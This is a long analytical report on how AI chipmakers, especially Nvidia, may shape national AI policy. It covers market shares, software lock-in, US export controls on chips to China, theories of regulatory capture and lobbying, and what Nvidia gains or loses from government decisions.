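# How AI Chipmakers Influence National AI Policy

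## Chipmakers, national AI policy and the claim to be tested

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote in his testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee of 3 December 2026 that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips, and senators wanted to know how some of those chips had reached China despite American restrictions.

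Huang went on to describe how China and others might get restricted technology, so he was admitting that he had underrated smugglers and spies, not that Nvidia had any influence over governments. Yet earlier in the same three pages he gave the senators his principles for American AI policy: the world's AI infrastructure should use American technology, the United States should get the best chips first and get the most of them, and open models (AI systems that anyone can download and modify) matter to American innovation. He added that the government sets policy and Nvidia complies, but Nvidia would gain customers if the world built its AI on American technology.

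Companies that design AI chips advise governments, lobby them, sell to them and sometimes fund their projects. This mix of roles has led to the claim that chipmakers shape national AI policy more than anyone acknowledges, and that their interest in selling computing power affects policies meant to make AI safe.

### Accelerators and the companies behind them

An accelerator is a chip that does many calculations at the same time. Training an AI model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and most of those multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip that does thousands at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor. Computer games pose a similar problem, since each pixel on the screen needs much the same calculation, which is how Nvidia, a games company, came to dominate AI. Nvidia brought out its graphics processing unit, or GPU, in 1999, according to ABC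 News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used Nvidia chips to create AlexNet, a program that taught itself to recognise what is in a photograph, and the company then moved its investment towards AI.

Nvidia, AMD and Intel design accelerators for sale to others. Google and Amazon design theirs mainly for their own cloud services, although both have begun to sell to outside customers. Huawei supplies the Chinese market. "Chipmaker" is a loose term, because most of these companies outsource manufacturing, usually to the Taiwanese company TSMC. According to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), TSMC fabricates the in-house chips of all five big American companies that now design their own. Another firm often works between the company and the manufacturer. Google, for example, draws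 up the overall architecture of its chip, the TPU, while the chip designer Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. Huawei relies mainly on plants inside China.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares these companies' chips in "H100 equivalents", because one chip may do many times the work of another. It takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides by the same figure for Nvidia's H100, and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100s. The measure uses chip specifications, and real performance can differ. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments in the same unit for the last quarter of 2025, and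 the shares below, except Nvidia's, are calculated from those figures.

| Designer | Accelerators | Shipped, Q4 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Data-centre GPUs | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | TPU | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | Instinct | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | Trainium, Inferentia | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | Ascend | 132,000 | 2.9% |

Intel does not appear. It once led Nvidia in the chip business, but its accelerators have had little success.

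Published figures for Nvidia's share vary a good deal. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts it at over 60% of all AI computing power, and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) at about three-fifths in November 2026. Tom's Hardware gave roughly 70% in May. *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, gave about 90% of the accelerator market in August. Much of the gap probably comes from the chips that Google and Amazon build for themselves. Without those two companies in the table, Nvidia's share rises to 89%. The higher figure has been more realistic for a government that wants to buy accelerators and install them in its own building, though less so now that Google and Amazon sell to others. The lower figure better describes how much of the world's AI depends on Nvidia. Google depends on it less than most. Epoch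 AI found that at the end of 2025 Google held more AI computing power than any other company, thanks to its own chips.

NVIDIA's lead is larger in revenue than in computing power. For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion, about double that of a year earlier. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion, or 93%. The company kept about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct cost of its products, and its net income was $65.3 billion. AMD's whole data-centre business took in $6.7 billion in the latest quarter covered by an August Huxiu report, even after growing by more than 100%.

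China is the exception because of US and Chinese government policy. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investment firm's note that relies on figures from the market researcher IDC, puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 34% in the first half of 2026 and Huawei's at 28%. Nvidia's shipments there had fallen by 44% in a year, to 678,000 accelerators. US restrictions kept Nvidia's best chips out, while the Chinese government pushed data centres towards domestic suppliers. Tom's Hardware expected the Chinese policy to hold Nvidia back even where the US allowed sales.

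### CUDA and the cost of leaving Nvidia

Some rival chips are good, but customers stay with Nvidia partly because of software. Programmers use CUDA, a platform Nvidia introduced in 2006, to run work other than graphics on its GPUs. ServerNews' *Без CUDA никуда?* (2026) explains that developers built the toolkits for AI on top of CUDA over many years, which tied data-centre operators to Nvidia's hardware.

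A customer who switches from Nvidia has to pay for engineering work as well as new chips. Engineers must replace the code that only works with CUDA, tune the programs for hardware with different memory and different connections between chips, and then check that the models still behave as before. Expensive machines may sit half idle during this work. Switching is therefore worthwhile only if the rival's chip is a good deal cheaper or better.

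Sources disagree on whether this hold is weakening. ServerNews, following the investment site The Motley Fool, argues that it is. Liang (2026), in *How AMD and Anthropic plan to build an AI factory*, describes AMD and the AI developer Anthropic working on large systems that don't use CUDA. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reports that smaller rivals were winning converts even before Huang's brief resignation in November 2026. But Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which counts the chips researchers name in published papers, found that Nvidia still dominated, even though mentions of AMD rose from 251 in 2025 to 472 in 2026 and mentions of Huawei's Ascend 910 rose from 137 to 213.

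These findings are more consistent than they seem. Huxiu reports that Anthropic has contracts worth tens of billions of dollars for other companies' chips. It can spread the cost of rewriting software over all of them, but a university with one cluster or a ministry setting up its first national computing centre cannot. If this is right, public buyers will be among the last to stop depending on CUDA, and a government's first large purchase matters beyond its price because later purchases tend to come from the same supplier.

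### The policies a chipmaker can affect

National AI policy covers everything a government does about AI through strategy, spending, trade rules and regulation. Four parts matter most to a company that sells accelerators.

National strategies come first in time. They set out what a government wants from AI and how much computing power it thinks the country needs, and Nvidia can use a target for new data centres to forecast sales. Governments also buy accelerators for universities, research institutes and their own departments. Those that want "sovereign AI", the capacity to build and run AI on infrastructure, data and skills they control, have become a distinct class of customer. Export controls determine which foreign buyers a chipmaker may serve. Finally, rules on AI models bind developers rather than chipmakers, but they can affect the chip market indirectly, for example when a law attaches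 duties to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Huang's remarks on open models concern rules of this kind, although Nvidia's main business is hardware.

Much of the argument about Nvidia concerns export controls. The International Trade Administration, the export-promotion arm of the US Commerce Department, says that 95% of American goods leave the country without a licence. Exporters must work out whether a product falls in the remaining 5%, and look into who the buyer is and what the buyer will do with it. For most commercial goods that do need a licence, the company applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), another part of the Commerce Department. The bureau's *Determine what is subject to the EAR* explains that the export regulations also cover software and technology, and that they still apply after a product has left America, so a sale from one foreign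 country to another, or a transfer within a single country, can need a licence.

A licence requirement is not quite a ban, because officials can approve or refuse each sale. They can also change how strictly they judge applications while leaving the requirement in place. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to stay within earlier limits, shows how much these decisions can affect a company's sales. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of the chips that quarter. It then took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth (NVIDIA, 2025). In January 2026, by contrast, BIS issued a rule under which it would consider applications to sell Nvidia's more powerful H200 and AMD's MI325X to China case by case, subject to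 conditions on security and supply (ABC News). Neither step required a vote in Congress, so a company that wants to influence export policy may need to persuade only a few officials or the president.

### Five premises

The claim about chipmakers and policy is really five claims, and people who argue about it often slide from one to another.

1. Chipmakers have a large stake in national AI policies.
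2. They have means of influencing those policies.
3. Policies have changed because of that influence.
4. Governments and companies acknowledge the influence poorly.
5. The chipmakers' interest conflicts with safety-relevant policy, that is, with measures meant to reduce serious harm from AI, whether or not anyone has shown that they do.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, combined several of these in one question at the December hearing. She asked how Huang had spent years raising Nvidia's profits by putting national security at risk, "and why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Her question assumes that profit was the motive, that the government gave way, and that the result was dangerous. She may be right about all three, but each needs its own evidence.

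A large financial stake in a policy does not give a chipmaker control over it. The US government restricted Nvidia's H20 chip even though the company stood to lose billions of dollars.

Access to officials also does not prove influence over policy. Huang told the senators that President Trump had telephoned him twice during his short absence from Nvidia, and that Vice President Vance had offered to have officials reassure the company's board about his return (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Few chief executives can expect that kind of attention, but the White House initiated these contacts, and they concerned who should run Nvidia. They make it very plausible that Huang could get a hearing on export rules, but they do not establish that any rule changed as a result.

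When a policy moves in the direction a chipmaker wanted, the government may have had its own reasons. A president who wants American technology to spread abroad and a company that sells it abroad will agree on a lot, even if neither has persuaded the other. The premise that the chipmaker caused the policy change is the hardest of the five to prove, and much commentary skips it.

Whether chipmakers' influence is acknowledged probably depends on the country. Nvidia's role in American export policy is no secret after a televised hearing with hostile questions from both parties. But public attention is not disclosure, because the public cannot learn from a Senate dispute which officials met which executives, or what a ministry in another country heard from a supplier before it wrote its strategy.

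The conflict with safety also needs separate evidence, partly because the senators were talking about national security. Some measures help both to keep chips from the Chinese military and to prevent serious harm from AI systems, but a rule can do one without the other. A chipmaker might also oppose a safety measure and lose, or win government support for something unrelated to any safety measure, such as a bigger computer for the country's universities.

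## What it means for a company to shape policy

Whether chipmakers have changed national AI policy depends partly on what counts as changing it. A company can ask for a rule, get a meeting with a minister, or persuade a ministry to focus on one problem instead of another. It can also benefit without asking for anything, because officials want to keep it happy. Political scientists have separate terms for these, and evidence of one often doesn't show that the others happened.

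### Lobbying, access and the agenda

Lobbying is communicating with officials to influence their decisions, while access is being able to get their attention. The two usually go together, but not always. A small chip designer might write to every member of a committee and get no reply, whereas Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has received calls from the president.

Agenda-setting happens before anyone has a decision to make. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for companies playing some perspectives or data up and others down, setting the priorities of a policy discussion, or framing a problem in a way that suits them. Officials may then adopt the same view. A ministry that begins by asking how many accelerators the country needs has skipped the question of what it needs them for, which would suit a supplier whether or not the supplier influenced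 the ministry.

The political theorist Steven Lukes described three "faces" of power in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). The first is winning an open dispute. The second, which Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had pointed out in 1962, is keeping an issue from ever coming to a decision. Lukes added a third, which is shaping what people want so that no dispute arises. For example, a chipmaker might oppose a bill on location verification, meaning technical ways to check which country a chip is in after its sale. It might get the bill voted down, or get a committee chairman to leave it off the schedule. Under the third face, lawmakers might think chip exports are so obviously good for the country that nobody drafts the bill. This third face is very hard to prove, since lawmakers can come to favor exports without Nvidia's influence.

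### Influence without a request

Charles Lindblom explained in *Politics and Markets* (1977) why a company might not have to do any of this. Governments in market economies need jobs and investment, and businesses decide whether to provide them. Officials who want to stay in office therefore look after business without being told to. Influence that comes from a government's dependence on a company is called structural power. Lindblom was writing about business in general, but a government that wants accelerators depends more narrowly on one or two suppliers and on the software its programmers already know. Nvidia also depends on governments, as the H20 restriction showed.

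Business does not get everything it wants, and Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, offers one reason. He studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and argued that managers tend to get their way when voters and journalists aren't paying attention. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* quotes him as saying that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much the public cares. The managers relied on their capacity for lobbying and on the deference of legislators, and Culpepper thought campaign donations mattered much less. Legislators defer, he argues, because political parties have little reason to build expertise on a subject that wins no votes.

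This kind of influence can look like nothing happening. *Quiet politics* (2011), a book review, describes a Dutch committee that managers dominated. The committee left in place companies' defences against hostile takeovers, which mattered most to the managers.

Chip sales to China get televised hearings, but hardly anyone outside the industry follows the specification for a national computing centre or the definition of chip performance in a licensing rule. If Culpepper is right that companies have more influence when the public pays less attention, chipmakers should do best in procurement and technical definitions and worst on sales to China. A clear win for Nvidia on those sales would count against his argument, or at least suggest that access to the president can make up for public hostility. In a later article, Culpepper maintained that quiet politics seemed "alive and well" even though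 populists had drawn more public attention to business.

James Kwak's idea of cultural capture (2013), as quoted by Wei and colleagues, is that officials are more likely to adopt the positions of people they see as their own kind, people they know socially, and people they believe to have higher status. Kwak was describing financial regulation, but cultural capture could plausibly also help the head of the world's largest AI chip company influence officials. One expert whom Wei interviewed spoke of politicians who want to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

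### Capture

Discussions of regulatory capture usually go back to the economist George Stigler, although he never used that phrase in his 1971 article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that industries as a rule acquire the regulation they live under, and that it works mainly for their benefit. The state can compel people, which no company can, and he expected industries to want four things from it: cash subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures that hold back substitutes or encourage complementary products, and price-fixing. Airlines, for example, supported federal subsidies to airports. A chipmaker has much the same reason to favour public money for data centres.

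Stigler tried the idea out on trucks. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railways. He fitted an equation to the states' limits:

weight limit = a + b × (trucks on farms) + c × (average length of rail haul) + d × (share of high-quality roads)

He reasoned that farmers would insist on heavy trucks, that railways would mind trucks less where rail freight travelled long distances, and that the public would tolerate heavy trucks on strong roads. All three factors worked in the direction he expected. Together they accounted for about half of the variation between states in weight limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

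A correlation like this shows that the rules suited certain groups, but not that those groups obtained the rules. Truck weight limits in Texas and Louisiana are better evidence. Those states limited a truck to a load of 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. A truck does the same damage to a road however many stations it serves, but one that serves a single station does not compete with trains, so the distinction makes sense only as protection for the railways.

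Economists have since softened Stigler's thesis. A ProMarket essay for the article's fiftieth anniversary lists first among its weaknesses that Stigler "overclaims". Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports that Sam Peltzman still defends the broader insight, but in a less absolute form. He points out that even rules that improve health or safety can favour large firms, which bear compliance costs more easily. American export controls fit Stigler's general rule badly. Nobody supposes that Nvidia acquired the H20 restriction for its own benefit, so Stigler would have had to count it among his exceptions.

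Definitions of capture differ so much that the same event can count as capture under one and not under another. Ernesto Dal Bó, cited in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), defines it as the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any form, so a single letter that changed a policy would count. Wei and colleagues require both a policy outcome against the public interest and industry influence that brought it about, so they don't count a company persuading a government to adopt a good policy. A stricter sense, closer to the ordinary meaning of the word, is a lasting state in which a public body serves an industry's interest in place of the public's, which one favourable export rule would not be enough to show.

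### What researchers have found about the AI industry

Wei conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 to find out how companies influence American AI policy. Ten were with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, five with academics and other researchers, and two with congressional staffers, one current and one former. The team did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei asked each expert what AI regulation should achieve and which companies took part in making it. He then showed them a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

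Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. As an example of agenda-setting, the experts described companies telling policymakers to avoid regulation so that the United States can win an "AI arms race" with China. Ten experts described influence through academia, nine described control of information, seven described the status of executives, and seven described influence through the media. Only four thought donations and gifts were important at the time, which agrees with Culpepper's view of managers.

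Stigler's followers worry about companies that welcome strict rules because the rules keep competitors out, but only three of the experts mentioned competition. Most of the experts feared that regulation would be weak or absent. Many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had, but most did not believe that it had captured American AI policy.

Wei and colleagues did not choose their experts at random, and they warn that the results may not hold outside the United States. The counts cover what the experts mentioned after seeing a list, so a mechanism mentioned 15 times did not necessarily change more laws than one mentioned four times. The experts also disagreed about what the public interest was, naming 14 different goals for regulation.

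In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture: 25 articles from a collection that researchers had compiled, and 75 Reuters articles from the months around three AI summits and the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act. They found 249 instances. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public discussion, and conduct that ignored or bent existing law. The most common argument, found in 16% of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

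The findings depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' own collection but only 3% of the Reuters sample. The articles were also hard to label. Two people read each one independently, and at first they agreed fully on only 21 of the 100 and had no label in common on 35. They then settled their differences by discussion. Causes are hard to establish for one of the 27 mechanisms, "government adopting industry framing", because an official who talks about an AI race may have got the idea from a chief executive or from a general. Birhane and colleagues say that their results do not show causal effects.

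### A test in five steps

To show that a company changed a particular policy, one has to look at the particular policy. Five pieces of evidence are worth collecting.

1. **Interest:** what the company stood to gain or lose, in money if possible.
2. **Request:** a dated record of the company asking for the policy, such as a letter, a filing or testimony.
3. **Access:** contact with the people who made the decision, before they made it.
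4. **Match:** a later change in policy that resembles the request, preferably in its details.
5. **Rival explanation:** the best account of the change that leaves the company out.

The main difficulty in showing that a company shaped a policy is ruling out that officials would have adopted it anyway. This rival explanation is weak if the policy has a feature that only the company could have wanted, as with the truck limits in Texas, or if officials were planning something else until the company stepped in. If officials announced the policy before they heard from the company, or other governments did the same thing without hearing from it, the rival explanation is strong.

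In a hypothetical case, a science ministry announces in March that it will build a national computing centre. A chipmaker writes in May to recommend one, its chief executive has dinner with the minister in June, and the September budget pays for it. The company had an interest in the centre, asked for it, had access to the minister and got a policy that matched its request, but the March announcement explains the centre without the company's involvement. The company may still have affected the details. If the ministry had 4,000 accelerators in mind in March and paid for 20,000 in September, it would be important to find out who suggested the larger number.

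In a hypothetical country, a chipmaker employs 5,000 engineers. A trade ministry official drafts a rule that would require the company to check where its chips end up. Her superior reads it, thinks of the engineers and shelves it. The company never hears of the draft. Because it made no request and held no meeting, the test detects no influence, although this is the power Lindblom described. Only the ministry's papers or an official willing to talk could reveal it.

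That is a weakness in the test, but treating silence as proof of power would be worse, because a company would then look most powerful wherever it had asked for nothing. Where the papers are missing, it may help a little to check whether countries in which the company employs nobody adopt such rules more often.

A chipmaker can also win a vote in parliament and then lose when officials implement the measure. Suppose it persuades a parliament to exempt accelerators below a certain speed from export licensing. The licensing office then writes the regulation, and its engineers decide to add together the speeds of all the chips a buyer could link up, so the company's main product needs a licence again. Someone who looked only at the vote would see clear influence, while someone who looked only at licences a year later would see no change. Stigler expected this sort of trouble, noting that the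 political process brings delay and lets powerful outsiders into an industry's affairs. What the company wanted should therefore be compared with the rule as officials apply it, though the vote is still evidence that the company could influence parliament.

Even with all five pieces in place, some doubt will usually remain. Often the most one can say is that a government would probably have acted anyway, but later or on a smaller scale.

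### When advice becomes undue influence

Governments can hardly write sensible rules about chips without talking to the people who design them. A licensing official needs to know how thousands of chips perform together and how a buyer might get around a limit. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, and say technical expertise is particularly important in AI. A company's stake in a decision is therefore not a reason to ignore what it says.

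Companies that give policymakers useful advice tend to mix in self-serving advice. One of the experts in the study, a former congressional staffer, remembered a hearing where people from a cryptocurrency exchange offered "genuinely helpful information" along with points that suited the company. *Law Proofing the Future* describes the same problem in AI, where policymakers who know they lack knowledge turn to those who have it, mostly dominant companies with their own interests.

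Independent advice is hard to find. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point worked for big technology companies or taken money from them. Rival chipmakers are only a partial check on each other. AMD is willing to correct what Nvidia says about AMD's chips, but both companies gain if a ministry buys twice as many accelerators.

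Advice can reasonably be called undue influence when officials cannot check it but rely on it for a decision in which the adviser has a stake. It is also undue if the adviser withholds facts that would have changed the officials' minds, or answers a technical question in a way that settles a political one without saying so. Nvidia can tell a government how many accelerators it would take to train a model of a given size in three months, but it has no special knowledge of whether the country should train such a model, rent one, or spend the money on hospitals.

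For a supplier's plan to count as advice, officials must also be able to turn it down freely. They can't if they expect their ministry to wait longer for its chips as a result. Secrecy makes abuse easier because outsiders can't check the advice either, but a private briefing may still be harmless, and making it public doesn't ensure that it won't mislead.

### Three senses of "unacknowledged"

The complaint that chipmakers' influence goes unacknowledged can mean that their contacts with officials are missing from public lobbying registers, that governments use a company's advice in strategies and other documents without crediting the company, or that researchers have neglected chipmakers. Any of these can be true without the others. For instance, a company might declare every meeting, and a ministry might still copy the company's phrases into a national strategy without attribution.

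There is little research on how companies of any kind influence AI policy. Wei and colleagues searched for writing on AI governance that mentioned capture, found 255 articles and kept 120. Most of the 120 were about other topics, and often discussed capture for only a few sentences to a paragraph.

In this small literature, chipmakers get less attention than the companies that build AI models. The experts in the interview study talked mainly about developers, companies that deploy AI, and trade associations. "Hardware producers" were one of eight categories of participant, alongside cloud companies, investors and hired lobbyists. The experts' focus may partly reflect Wei's definition of AI policy as policy meant to regulate, restrict or promote general-purpose AI systems. Experts given that definition would probably think of the AI Act before chip licences.

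The same search also found *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a long paper by Girish Sastry and colleagues on how governments could use control over chips to govern AI. Wei's team left it out of the final 120, presumably because it contained too little about industry influence. Scholars in general have written more about chips as a tool for governments than about chip companies as political actors.

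Birhane and colleagues include Nvidia in what they call "Big AI", but their totals cover the whole group, which also contains Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and several AI developers. They also chose their Reuters articles from periods around summits and the AI Act, when the news was mostly about rules for AI models. Google is hard to classify in any such count because it designs accelerators, rents out computing power and builds models, so a study of its lobbying is partly a study of a chipmaker. The neglect is mainly of companies like Nvidia and AMD, which make their money by selling chips to others.

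Sovereign AI is the main exception. Yew, Creasey and Venkatasubramanian (2025) argue in *'Sovereignty' Myth-Making in the AI Race* that Nvidia and the big cloud companies shape how governments talk about sovereignty by selling it to them as a service. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare today's deals with oil concessions in the Middle East, and set a map of sovereign AI projects that Nvidia showed investors in 2024 beside a 1942 map from the oil company Esso. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect because oil companies came for a resource the host country already had, while AI companies present themselves as bringing one.

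This work treats a chipmaker as a political actor in its own right, and it is directly relevant to agenda-setting and to Lukes's third face of power. But it covers what companies say and sell, and doesn't trace a company's request to a ministry through to a changed decision. Researchers seem to have studied chipmakers' direct dealings with officials less than the companies' rhetoric, though a few studies are too small a sample to be sure. Journalists and senators seem to have asked more about those dealings than academics have.

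## What chipmakers gain or lose from government decisions

Nvidia's accounts show fairly well what the company has lost in China and roughly how much it depends on a few cloud companies, but almost nothing about what it earns from governments.

### Sales to governments

The usual figure for Nvidia's sovereign AI sales is about $30 billion a year, or 14% of its revenue. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University brief, repeats this figure but qualifies it with "reportedly". It fits the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, when Nvidia's revenue was $215.9 billion. Nvidia's total quarterly revenue has grown by 70% since then. If the sovereign share stayed at 14%, governments and their partners spent about $16 billion in the quarter to October 2026, but no newer sovereign total seems to be public to confirm this.

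Nvidia does not report sovereign sales separately. Since the quarter that ended in April 2026, it has split data-centre revenue into one line for hyperscalers (the few very large cloud companies) and one for everyone else. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in August that the second line covers sovereign buyers, regional cloud firms and companies' own data centres, according to Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from ...*. The second line came to $47.5 billion in the latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That figure is not an upper limit on sovereign sales, because Nvidia counts chips that a ministry rents from Microsoft in the hyperscalers' line.

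Nvidia's breakdown of sales by country doesn't show how much governments buy. Public bodies tend to buy through a server maker or distributor, so Nvidia classes them as indirect customers, while the breakdown goes by where the direct customer has its headquarters. If a Gulf state buys its national computer from an American server company, the chips in it count as American sales. In the quarter to July 2026, customers based outside the United States, Taiwan and China, including all those in Europe, the Gulf, Japan and India, accounted for only $1.3 billion of $96.2 billion in sales, according to Nvidia's quarterly filing, which opencapital.sh reproduces.

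It is also unclear what makes a sale sovereign. Meinhardt and colleagues found 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported an "AI factory", its name for a data centre designed as a complete system for AI. Nvidia's partner was often a telecom operator. Nvidia could call a sale sovereign whether the operator bought the chips because the government had promised to rent them or would have bought them regardless of policy.

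Forecasts are just as easy to misread. The $200 billion projection in the Stanford brief is for cumulative revenue, not annual sales. The brief cites The Economist's *Nvidia's lucrative new Artificial Intelligence customers are foreign governments*, which gives the figure as an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies of revenue "over the coming years". Over five years that would be $40 billion a year, not far above the $30 billion already reported. Still, $30 billion is more than the annual revenue of AMD's whole data-centre business at its recent rate.

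### A few large customers

Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion, or 52%, of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October. In the first half of the fiscal year, three direct customers made up 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue, according to the July filing. Nvidia doesn't name them, and some may be manufacturers that assemble servers for other companies. In the same filing, Nvidia reports that an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by renting computing power from Nvidia's customers, so some of the cloud companies' demand for chips depends on this one company.

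Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are developing their own chips but still buy Nvidia's. In August 2026, Nvidia announced that Amazon's cloud division would install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs, CIO Dive reports. But a customer with its own chip can threaten to use it instead when negotiating prices, and The Economist adds that the cloud giants' size gives them bargaining power over suppliers. A ministry buying its first cluster has neither advantage. Meinhardt and colleagues think Nvidia works with governments and telecom operators partly to broaden its customer base, since analysts expect the hyperscalers to spend less on its products over time.

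### Lost sales in China

Losses in China are easier to follow because companies have to write down inventory they can't sell. The $4.5 billion charge on the H20 cut Nvidia's gross margin to about 61% in the quarter to April 2025, compared with 75% a year later. H20 sales fell by $4 billion in the following quarter, according to Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat*. By the quarter to October 2025, they were only about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of that quarter's earnings call.

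The US government then began to grant licences for some H20s in August 2025 and for small amounts of the stronger H200 in February 2026. This time the Chinese government restricted the sales. Nvidia took another charge, of $0.4 billion, and its shipments under the H200 licences were less than 1% of data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, according to the July filing. These chips must pass through the United States for inspection, where they incur a 25% tariff that Nvidia has not been able to pass on to customers.

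Customers based in China still accounted for $7.9 billion of Nvidia's sales that quarter. Some of that came from gaming and workstation chips, which Nvidia can still ship there. The rest presumably includes chips that Chinese companies bought for use in other countries.

Nvidia's charges of $4.9 billion are small beside the $65.3 billion it earned in its latest quarter. It probably lost more in sales it never made, which don't appear in any accounts. In November 2025 Huang put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, equal to nearly a quarter of Nvidia's revenue for that fiscal year. But this was a seller's estimate of an opportunity, and Nvidia would have had to share the market with Huawei and get permission from two governments. Kress warned the same month that Nvidia needed access to China to remain competitive (Fortune, 2025). A year later, Nvidia left China out of its $130 billion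 forecast for the quarter to January 2027 (Wraight, 2026, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*).

Nvidia lists other government decisions as risks without estimating what they would cost. Rules on AI models, such as the European Union's AI Act, could raise its customers' costs and reduce their number. Restrictions on open models could hurt Nvidia because those models create demand for its chips. In the July filing, Nvidia says that even bills that never pass can do damage, and it attributes Chinese suspicions about the H20 to American proposals to require certain features in chips. Companies tend to err on the side of listing a risk, since investors can sue over those they leave out. The list is therefore only weak evidence that these rules would cost Nvidia much, though it is good evidence that the company pays attention to them.

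### If Nvidia sells every chip it can make

Nvidia's revenue more than doubled in the year after it lost most of its Chinese data-centre business, which suggests an objection to everything above. If a chipmaker already sells all it can make, closing a market only moves chips to other buyers. Likewise, a ministry that orders 10,000 chips for sovereign AI from a sold-out supplier mostly delays another customer's order.

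Nvidia's statements support the objection. On the November 2025 call, executives described cloud companies as sold out and named power, financing, memory and chip manufacturing as constraints. *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company told investors that demand for its chips was growing by 100% but that it expected revenue to grow by 70% in the next fiscal year. By November it had raised the forecast to about 75%, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). Nvidia has reason to tell investors that demand exceeds supply, but it also warned of "certain supply constraints" in its July filing.

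A hypothetical example shows how much depends on supply. Suppose a chipmaker can make 100 chips a year for $10,000 each. It could sell all 100 at home for $30,000 each, earning $20,000 per chip, or up to 40 of them in a second country for $35,000 each, earning $25,000 per chip.

| | Profit if the second country is open | Profit if it is closed | Cost of closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply fixed at 100 chips | 60 × $20,000 + 40 × $25,000 = $2.2 million | 100 × $20,000 = $2.0 million | $0.2 million (9%) |
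| Supply can grow to 140 chips | 100 × $20,000 + 40 × $25,000 = $3.0 million | 100 × $20,000 = $2.0 million | $1.0 million (33%) |

If supply is fixed, the closure costs the company only the $5,000 difference in price on each of the 40 chips, because home buyers take them instead. If supply can grow, the company never makes those chips, so it loses the full $25,000 profit on each, five times as much.

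A tariff can reverse the first result. If the company had to pay 25% of the foreign price in tariffs, it would make $16,250 on each chip it sold abroad, less than at home. With 100 chips to sell, it would do better to sell only at home, but with 140 it would still want to sell in the second country too.

Nvidia is probably close to the first row of the table in any one quarter and closer to the second over several years. Its commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, and Kerravala quotes Kress as saying its supply agreements run to the end of the decade. Nvidia bases these orders on the sales it expects, so it will presumably order less if it expects China to stay closed. But its suppliers may not be able to expand on request, and customers also need land and electricity for their data centres.

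Even in the short run, chips don't always move easily from one market to another, as Nvidia's write-off of the H20 showed.

### Why a sold-out company still wants more markets

Selling in a second market can raise prices in the first. In the example with fixed supply, home buyers compete for 60 chips when the other country is open but can have all 100 when it is closed. If that competition raised the home price to $33,000, closure would cost the company another $180,000, nearly doubling its loss. Nvidia's results show little sign of this effect so far. In each of the three quarters to October 2026, it kept about 75 cents of every dollar of sales after the direct cost of its products, despite almost no data-centre sales in China. It expects 71 to 72 cents in the next quarter, but margins can fall for many reasons.

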